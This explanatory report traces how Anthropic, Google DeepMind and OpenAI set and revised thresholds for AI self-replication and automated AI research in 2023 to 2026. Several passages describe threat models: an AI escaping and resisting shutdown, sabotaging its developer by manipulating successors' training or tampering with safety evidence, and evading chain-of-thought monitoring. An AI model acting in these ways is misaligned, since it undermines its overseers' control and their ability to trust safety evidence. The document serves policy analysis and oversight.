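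Governments took up the idea the same month at the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks. Ministers from more than two dozen countries issued a statement recognising that severe risks could come from AI able to evade human oversight, and naming autonomous replication and adaptation without human approval as one way this might happen. The statement did not commit any country to a particular test or threshold.

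### Anthropic's checkpoint

Five months later Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint and made automated AI research a trigger instead. When a model reached the checkpoint, the company would speed up its work on stronger safeguards but would not have to apply them.

Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because these might miss new risks or prove too cautious. Staff would instead have to make a convincing case that a model was far enough from each threshold. One critic disliked losing the old rule, under which a particular test score led to a particular response, and argued that the new policy depended much more on the judgement of senior staff at a company with strong reasons to release its models. The old rule was less objective than it looked, since Anthropic chose the tasks and could change them, but outsiders could at least compare a reported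 score with the number in the policy.

The same critic complained that Anthropic had changed the replication threshold substantially without explaining why. The critic wrote that self-replication was already concerning and that automated AI research seemed potentially catastrophic, and asked why Anthropic would wait for the more dangerous ability before requiring stronger protection.

Anthropic explains the 2024 change in the changelog of its July 2026 policy. It had used replication as a trigger in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the potential threats. It came to believe that replication abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", would not require the next level of safeguards.

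This frank account of how the line came to be there fits the arithmetic above, since a model that usually failed the tasks could have crossed it. But it answers only part of the complaint, because it explains why early signs of replication should not trigger stronger safeguards without saying what level of replication should. The 2023 policy had described a higher level, at which a model was clearly able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Anthropic could have moved its trigger up to that level, but the changelog records no later version that did so. Some people suspected companies of moving such lines for their own convenience, a charge also made about other thresholds.

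Anthropic continued to worry about AI acting against its developer, but paid more attention to AI that could do so without escaping. In the notes to a May 2025 revision of its policy, it explained that the dangers it associated with its lower threshold for automated research generally came from "autonomous internal sabotage" by AI systems and did not depend on the theft of weights. Its 2026 policy has a threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raised the odds of a later global catastrophe.

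For now, Anthropic expects this to apply mostly to AI that works inside AI companies. Such an AI might manipulate how its successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. It would not need to escape, because it would already be able to use its developer's computers and would lose that access by leaving. People would also have no reason to switch it off unless they noticed what it was doing.

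An AI that stays on its developer's servers is in one way easier to deal with, because the developer still holds the weights and can delete them. But an escaped AI is exposed once somebody finds a copy on a server where it should not be. People who expect developers to monitor their own systems well may therefore worry more about escape, while those who doubt it may worry more about sabotage.

### Google and OpenAI

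Google removed its autonomy threshold in February 2025. Version 2.0 of its framework kept thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and machine learning research, but not for replication, and the main text does not explain why (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Version 2.0 added a part on "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI deliberately undermines human control, which the first version had left for later. It sets two levels. At the lower one, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google planned to respond by automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, that monitoring is no longer enough, and Google was still looking for a response. The threshold for an AI acting on its own thus came to depend on whether it could hide its actions rather than whether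 it could support itself.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research together with misalignment. None of them has a threshold for replication. Google notes that its measures against weight theft also protect against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Replication, which once had a danger level of its own, has therefore become one of several reasons for good security.

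In April 2025, OpenAI split model autonomy into separate parts in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Self-improvement became a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards, while replication became a "research category", which OpenAI would study further. Under the framework, OpenAI could make replication a tracked category if models made progress in it.

A risk must meet five criteria to become a tracked category at OpenAI. The ability behind it must have a plausible path to severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy.

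OpenAI explained that its threat models for replication, meaning its accounts of how the ability would lead to harm, were not yet mature enough. It did not say which of the five criteria replication failed. Replication seems to fit the last one well, because the argument for the milestone is that people might be unable to undo an escape. The path to severe harm is a more likely weakness. An AI that pays for its own servers has not yet injured anybody, and explaining how it would go on to kill thousands of people requires assuming some further ability.

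In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself counted as critical even if it hurt nobody. The 2025 definition also requires the ability to commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, and to do all of this without using any ability from a tracked category. A model that spread by breaking into other people's computers would probably fall under cybersecurity instead. Breaking in is one of the more obvious ways for an AI to get computers, so the replication category now covers much less than its name suggests.

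Some readers thought OpenAI was taking replication more seriously than before. Fortune (2025) reported that several people had praised the update on social media, in part for its stronger emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, is also favourable to the new research categories. These readers had some reason for their view, because replication had moved from one clause in the definition of model autonomy to a heading of its own. But the new heading could not stop OpenAI from developing a model, as the 2023 clause could have.

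OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, described the company's tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. Replication had entered policy largely because people could test for it, and AISI released its 86 tasks in the same year that OpenAI set replication aside. Testers had made more progress on measuring the ability than anyone had on explaining what a replicating AI would do next.

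OpenAI still treats the inability to shut down a model as serious, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes it in the definition of "loss of control", along with the inability to direct or modify a model reliably. Much of the practical worry about escape now falls under cybersecurity. The 2025 framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills that could also act for long periods without direction might get past the restrictions and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

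In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting its framework again, and that its forthcoming model, Astra, had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. The break-in showed that the agents could get into another company's systems, an ability an AI might use to replicate, but not that they could have paid for their own computers or kept copies running.

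## Automated AI research, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic reduced autonomous replication to a checkpoint and replaced it with AI research as an ability that would require stronger safeguards. People worry about AI that can write training code or plan experiments because it could lead to dangerous abilities sooner, even though the work itself harms nobody.

### Why faster research could be dangerous

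Suppose that a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons is two years away at the current pace, and that safeguards against such help will take 18 months to build. The safeguards will be ready six months before the model. If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, the model will arrive after one year, six months before the safeguards. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, and even if the AI doing the research has no knowledge of weapons. The same arithmetic applies to defences against hacking and to methods for finding out whether a model has harmful goals.

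In 2024, Anthropic warned that automated AI research could bring "rapid, unpredictable advances" that might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) goes further, claiming that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats on the company's list, and more, develop very quickly. On this view, automated research comes before the other dangers and brings them closer, so a developer that watches for it is in effect watching for all of them.

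Anthropic's own testing would come under the same pressure. Its 2024 policy called for a full assessment of a model whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic estimated that more computing power and better algorithms had together been increasing effective compute about twelvefold a year. At that rate a fourfold rise takes nearly seven months, so the six-month rule applies first. At twice the pace it would take about three and a half months, close to the three-month schedule that Anthropic had just dropped because it led staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

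Automated research could also make the evidence about safety less reliable. Anthropic's 2026 policy warns that by this stage AI systems may do much of the analysis a company uses to judge whether its models are safe, so AI may have tampered with much of the key evidence. The company would also have less time to check its models.

One reply is that AI could also speed up work on safeguards. In the example above, if AI cut the 18 months needed for safeguards to nine, they would be ready three months before the dangerous model. This is possible, but a company would have to choose to use its AI for this work, and some safeguards depend on people outside the company. Faster AI research would not make a parliament pass laws faster or help hospitals replace their old computers.

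Another reply is that AI can't speed up some steps of research. Suppose writing and debugging code takes 60% of a project's time, and choosing experiments and waiting for them to run takes the other 40%. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 46% as long, which is about 2.2 times the old speed. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes 40% as long, so the most it can speed up is 2.5 times. Researchers could get around some of this limit by choosing projects that need more code and fewer experiments. The objection is therefore a reason to expect limited acceleration, but that could still be enough to make the safeguards late.

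### The company as the thing that improves

Seed AI was conceived as a single program that rewrites itself. In an AI company, models write and test code, staff decide which ideas to pursue, and large numbers of chips run the experiments. Together they produce a new model, which then helps build its successor. The company as a whole improves itself, and no model has to understand its own workings.

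A company could cross the threshold with models that are mediocre researchers if it had enough copies of them and enough chips, while a company with a brilliant model and few chips might not. Yudkowsky's seed AI could in principle have started in a small laboratory that nobody was watching, but automated research is most likely to take off in the few companies that already have the most computers and the best models.

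It also gives people more chances to notice and intervene. A company can record what its models do, and its staff can refuse to use a new model for research. Dario Amodei announced one such intervention, a 14-day wait, in November 2026. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommended in the same post, as The Straits Times reported, though he said Anthropic might lengthen it.

A wait of this kind limits how quickly models can help build their successors. However capable the models became, at most 26 in a row could do so in one year under a 14-day wait, and at most four under a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait makes little difference at a company that takes several months to develop each model, but it would matter much more if AI shortened that to a few weeks. Older models would keep working during the wait, so it would slow the process without stopping it. The wait also applies to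 only one company.

Treating a whole company as the improving system makes it hard to isolate the cause of an acceleration. A company's progress might speed up because of a better model, but also because of new staff, new chips or a lucky discovery. Anthropic rewrote its threshold several times in two years, partly to deal with this problem.

### Anthropic's threshold in 2024 and 2025

A model would meet the October 2024 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, judged by its performance on representative tasks. It would also meet the threshold if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling, the yearly growth in effective compute.

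Anthropic put a number on the second milestone by multiplying three estimates for the period from early 2018 to early 2024. The computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2 times a year, more efficient algorithms were worth a further 2.8 times, and improvements made after training were worth perhaps another three times, a figure the company called informal.

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Dramatic acceleration meant two years of progress in one year. At a gain of 35 times per year, that is 35 × 35, or 1,225 times, which Anthropic gave as roughly 1,000. The measure applied to the most capable model in the world, whoever made it, and Anthropic could use either an observed or a projected increase.

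A company could find in a test that a model was able to automate a junior researcher's work before that ability had any effect on progress. The threshold's other condition, a thousandfold increase, is itself an effect on progress. Because either condition was enough, the ability to automate a junior researcher's work would normally have triggered the safeguards first.

Anthropic planned to avoid running the full tests on every model by first checking whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that could not do these tasks could hardly replace a researcher, so Anthropic would rule out both thresholds for it. Once a model could do them, the company would specify the safeguards for the main threshold in more detail and start testing for that threshold.

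In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) keeps those safeguards unchanged. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. That level required security against thieves without government backing, and a written case that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. A model reached the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could cause the thousandfold acceleration. That level required a similar case and, at minimum, security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the weights.

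The argument for the milestone explains the stricter security. Unlike a stolen chatbot, a stolen model that can do AI research could speed up the thief's own AI progress. The thief might then quickly build dangerous models without the original company's safeguards.

### One threshold again, February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like".

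Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and replaced both levels with a single threshold. It covered AI able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. Anthropic chose to test only for AI research, because that probably suited current models best and was easier to assess. Under its working definition, a model would meet the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

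Matching an entry-level remote researcher is a much lower bar than matching a large team of the best researchers, so rewriting the policy removed an early warning. Anthropic seems to have been aware of this gap, since the new policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A separate threshold, for AI that could sabotage its developer, still serves part of the old level's purpose.

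The rewrite changed what crossing the threshold would lead to as well. Under the first version, as GovAI described it, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the 2026 policy, the strictest safeguards for automated research are recommendations for the whole industry. They ask a developer to argue convincingly that three things hold:

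- Nobody outside the company, including teams backed by the most capable governments, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models.
- The same is true of insiders with the highest level of access. The company would probably need controls that even its chief executive could not get around.
- Its models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

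Anthropic's own commitments were more limited. Its plans include logging all important AI development work, using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, and funding unusually ambitious security research. It committed to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have one can show that their own risks are contained. The commitment does not apply in a close race against careless rivals, though the company says it would also strongly consider a pause in other cases.

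### Nine times and eighty-one times

Readers of the February policy pointed out that "compress two years of progress into a single year" could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that each researcher got twice as much done. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning and gave an example in a footnote.

Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit three times as useful. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving the 81-fold growth in one year, so a threshold of 18 times, found by doubling nine, would be far too low.

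Anthropic added that doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. The footnote doesn't explain further, but the example shows why the difference is large. Half of normal progress comes from buying more computers, which researchers don't affect much. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, methods would contribute a factor of 9 in a year (3 × 3), and computing power would still contribute a factor of 3. The total would be a factor of 27, or one and a half times the normal pace. To reach a factor of 81, methods would have to improve by a factor of 27 in a year, which normally takes three years.

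The gap widens if extra research effort has diminishing returns. The third row of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that methods improve at a pace that rises with the square root of research effort.

| What AI changes | Gain from computing power | Gain from methods | Total for the year | Pace compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Methods improve at twice the pace | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
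| Researchers are twice as productive | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Methods improve at three times the pace | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

On this assumption, researchers would have to become nine times as productive for AI progress to double. A company could therefore correctly report that AI had doubled or tripled its staff's output while remaining well short of the threshold. A smaller rise in productivity would be enough if most of the normal progress came from methods rather than computing power.

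The April version also brought back two ways to meet the threshold: replacing Anthropic's whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic defined a competitive cost for the replacement as within a factor of five. It would count a doubling only if automated research plausibly explained a substantial part of it, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.

Earlier versions measured "doubled" against the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024, but the April version measured it against the rate Anthropic would expect if AI had contributed little to the research. The old baseline was a fixed number that outsiders could look up and dispute, whereas the new one is a hypothetical rate that Anthropic has to estimate.

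The choice of definition matters. The three-times figures in the footnote are only an example, but if they were right for 2026, an 81-fold increase in a year would count as doubled progress under the April definition and fall far short of the thousandfold increase that the 2024 definition required.

### AI help that only offsets a slowdown

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, tried to fix a problem caused by the April baseline. AI progress as a whole could be steady or slowing even if it would have been much slower without AI.

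In the footnote's normal year, the gain is nine times. Suppose that new chips arrive late and the easy ideas run out, so that researchers could manage only three times in a year without AI but still reach nine times with it. Without AI, the same gain would take two years (3 × 3 = 9), so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what people would have achieved alone. By the April baseline this looks like dramatic acceleration, although progress is no faster than before.

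Anthropic decided that this case would not count. The company reasoned that if other factors kept slowing progress as much as AI sped it up, there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue without accelerating. Steady progress also does not fit a threshold meant to mark the start of recursive self-improvement.

The July version therefore requires a company to double two baseline rates of progress. The first is the April baseline, the expected rate without AI. The second is the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. In the example, AI would now have to bring the year's gain to 81 times, four times the pace people could manage alone. The April version also required only that a continuing trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, while the July version requires that further acceleration seem likely.

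The argument about safeguards supports Anthropic's decision, because if AI progress is no faster than before, the people who build safeguards have as much time as before. But the slowdown might end. If the late chips arrived and the pace without AI went back to nine times, the same AI tools would raise it to 81 times, and the company would go from normal progress to the threshold almost at once. A company that waited to see the doubling would get no warning, even though AI had been doing much of its research for some time. Anthropic's definition counts progress the company expects as well as progress it observes, so it covers this case, but only if someone foresees the change.

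| Version | What would meet the threshold | Baseline for faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher, or doubled progress | Average for 2018 to early 2024 |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels | Average for 2018 to early 2024 |
| February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | 2018 to 2024 |
| April 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubled progress that AI plausibly explains | The expected rate without AI |
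| July 2026 | The same as April, with further acceleration likely | The expected rate without AI, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |

### After July 2026

In August Anthropic judged that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, though SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, noted that the company was less confident than before. On 2 November Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold. According to the Romanian report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, the company wrote that it had not identified significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, and might not do so in future.

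Eight days later it declared the threshold met. The day before that filing, the company had published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner pointed out that both can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

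The two statements do show that parts of the policy fit together awkwardly. The test for doubled progress applies to a whole company, but several of the policy's duties apply to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report on such a model leaves out important information. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, it is hard to tell which of these duties have begun.

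Anthropic was considering another update to the policy, meant to keep the development of its most advanced models under human control, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story about the first of the two November filings. Anthropic did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

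### OpenAI's and Google's research levels

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The leading sign of this is an AI agent that does a research scientist's work better than people can. The lagging sign is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. For example, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

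OpenAI's framework calls for stronger security for a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be enough. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so these levels may not last.

OpenAI's High level should come well before Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress, because High amounts to an assistant for every researcher. That at most roughly doubles the research staff, and in the footnote's example, doubling research effort speeds up progress by much less than a factor of two. OpenAI's Critical level is much further away, because a fivefold speed-up in the footnote's terms would mean multiplying effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000, in one year.

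The third version of Google DeepMind's framework also has two research levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it in AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration.

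The three companies agree that an ability and a speed are both worth watching, but they set different thresholds and baselines for them.

| Level | What the company measures | Baseline | Before or after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacing staff | Whether models can do the work of all research staff | Its own staff, at up to five times the cost | Probably before the full effect |
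| Anthropic, doubled progress | Pace of AI progress, observed or expected | Two rates, both without significant AI help | Before if forecast, after if observed |
| OpenAI, High | How much a model helps each researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Early in it |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading sign | Skill of a research agent | Human research scientists | Probably before the full effect |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging sign | Time taken by a new generation of model | OpenAI's progress in 2024 | Several months after |
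| Google, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Historical rates | After |
| Google, automation | Whether a model can do a whole team's work | Google's own teams, at similar cost | Probably before the full effect |

### Signs that come too late

In May 2026 a critic on LessWrong objected that OpenAI's Critical level would take effect only after years' worth of progress. The arithmetic of the lagging sign supports this. If a generation takes four weeks and "several months" means six, OpenAI would have produced six or seven generations before it met the condition, which would have taken two and a half years at its 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, the progress would have taken 15 months at that pace.

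Progress would also have been fast before it reached five times the old pace. If the pace rose steadily from normal to five times normal over one year, then stayed there for six months, the first year would contain three years of progress at the old pace and the next six months another two and a half. OpenAI would have to halt development after making five and a half years of progress in 18 months. If the argument for this milestone is right, the other dangerous abilities would have arrived during those 18 months.

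OpenAI can answer that the lagging sign is only one of two, and that the leading sign, a superhuman research agent, should appear first. Its other risk categories also have their own thresholds, so a model that became dangerously good at hacking during those months would trigger the cybersecurity safeguards whatever the pace of research. Both answers have some force, but they assume that people can run the tests and interpret them quickly enough when a new model arrives every four weeks. The leading sign also has no numerical threshold, so staff who are excited about a new research agent, or who don't want to stop work, could argue for months about whether it is better than a human scientist.

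A late sign has the advantage of being hard to dispute. A halt would be extremely expensive for OpenAI, and a company is more likely to halt if it has six months of records rather than only a forecast. Using the same sign for the warning and the halt is a mistake. OpenAI's High level could serve as the warning, but OpenAI has no level in the wide gap between giving each researcher an assistant and making progress five times as fast.

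A delay in noticing an acceleration also puts a company further behind as the pace rises. If a company always takes six months to collect the evidence and agree on what it means, it falls behind by six months of progress at the normal pace. At twice the pace, it falls behind by what would normally be a year of progress, and at five times the pace, by two and a half years. A procedure that worked well in 2024 could therefore fail later, even if people carried it out just as quickly and carefully.

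This objection applies less to Anthropic's threshold, because it is set at double the pace and lets the company act on a forecast. The November declaration relied on that provision. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it had noticed past accelerations only after they happened, and METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Google's acceleration level does not allow for forecasts, so it can serve only as a warning of further acceleration.

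## Whether the automated-research threshold can be detected in time

By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to show that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automated research, which was then the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so they could no longer measure how far it was from the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen of its own staff instead.

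### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic asked the sixteen employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest option was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

Five of the sixteen first gave another answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the original question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that questioning only the people with worrying answers may bias the result.

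METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR drew on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from use exists only after a release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model.

METR also objected that the survey asked about replacing researchers, when progress could speed up dramatically without that. AI could, for example, do all the coding, run the experiments and analyse the results while researchers all kept their jobs and chose the direction.

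The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, supported releasing the model but thought Anthropic's process for judging thresholds was "breaking down" and doubted that it would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. In July Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

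### Time horizons

METR's tests measure an AI's *time horizon*. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains this as the time a human expert would need for a task that the AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. One of the tasks, speeding up a program by moving its work to a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish such a task in minutes, but it fails about half the tasks of that length.

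METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and re-estimated the trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) reports that, on the new figures, horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Models would take about two and a half years to go from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month at the older rate, and about 16 months at the newer one.

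The tests stopped working for the best models soon afterwards. Fox noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the longest horizon measured by then, 12 hours, was close to the most METR could measure, because longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly every task in a set, its score shows only that its horizon is at least as long as the hardest tasks.

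Test tasks have to get longer as quickly as the models' horizon does. If the horizon grows tenfold a year, it doubles about every 110 days, so a team that needs four months to prepare tasks twice as long will fall behind. The tests are therefore most likely to fail when progress is fastest, which is when a company most needs them.

### Counting the work that AI does

Unlike outside testers, AI companies have the record of their own research as evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index used a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (the AI works with no human involved). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, where Claude "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work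 at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large parts of the task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages between staff, and sorted them into categories. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If Claude overrates its own contribution, both steps could inflate the result. A consistent bias would distort the trend less than the level, since it would affect both February and August.

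The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup would be larger if Claude also sped up the other 74%, and smaller if people spent the saved time checking Claude's results.

OpenAI's figures have a similar limit. On 6 September the company announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An *agent* here is a model with tools that let it act, mostly by writing and running code. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research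 Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and does not mean that they could replace three researchers.

OpenAI also found that its agents still needed a lot of human help. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI had far more computers than in 2025, so it could not credit the whole increase to the agents.

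Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published in October, gives one reason why agent hours can grow so much faster than research. By August, agents directed by staff were working six times as many hours as the staff themselves. Yet according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026), agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. The share of sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reported that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half the working week. More agents would not help those teams much, because staff could not keep up with the ones they had.

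Code is the easiest output to count but perhaps the hardest to interpret. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Each engineer was also contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to the company, but nobody thinks its models were improving 45 times as fast.

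### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The threshold refers to the pace of progress, so the most direct test is to measure that pace. METR did so between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR published the results on 5 November.

METR used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Allowing for other uncertainties, it estimated the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but thought it could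 be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the best outside measurement so far, made with unusual access, could not show whether the company was above or below it. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reported METR's caution that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

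The second caveat matters because one of the baselines in Anthropic's July policy is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in METR's comparison period and now rises by 19, which is 1.9 times as fast. If it had risen by 13 points a year during some earlier stretch, the current pace would be only about 1.5 times the policy's baseline.

The policy's other baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, and the actual pace was about 1.6 times that. On this simple reading, METR's central estimates fall short of the threshold. But the intervals are wide, and Anthropic can also count progress it expects.

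Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the project, came to the opposite conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the report and the policy. Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the previous section's illustration of diminishing returns, a factor of 12 would give a pace of about 2.2, close to METR's estimate. The agreement is weak support because METR doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them, and the 12 came from informal polls about a model that was only a few weeks old.

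Outsiders could not have found the acceleration by testing only public models. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos had been a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Zvi also traces how estimates of the acceleration grew from at least 1.5 times in Anthropic's September report on Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 in a later report on a smaller model, to METR's 1.9.

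Readers also have to take on trust much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. But he argued, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that details of what was driving the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, AI companies have a stronger reason to hide such evidence as their research accelerates.

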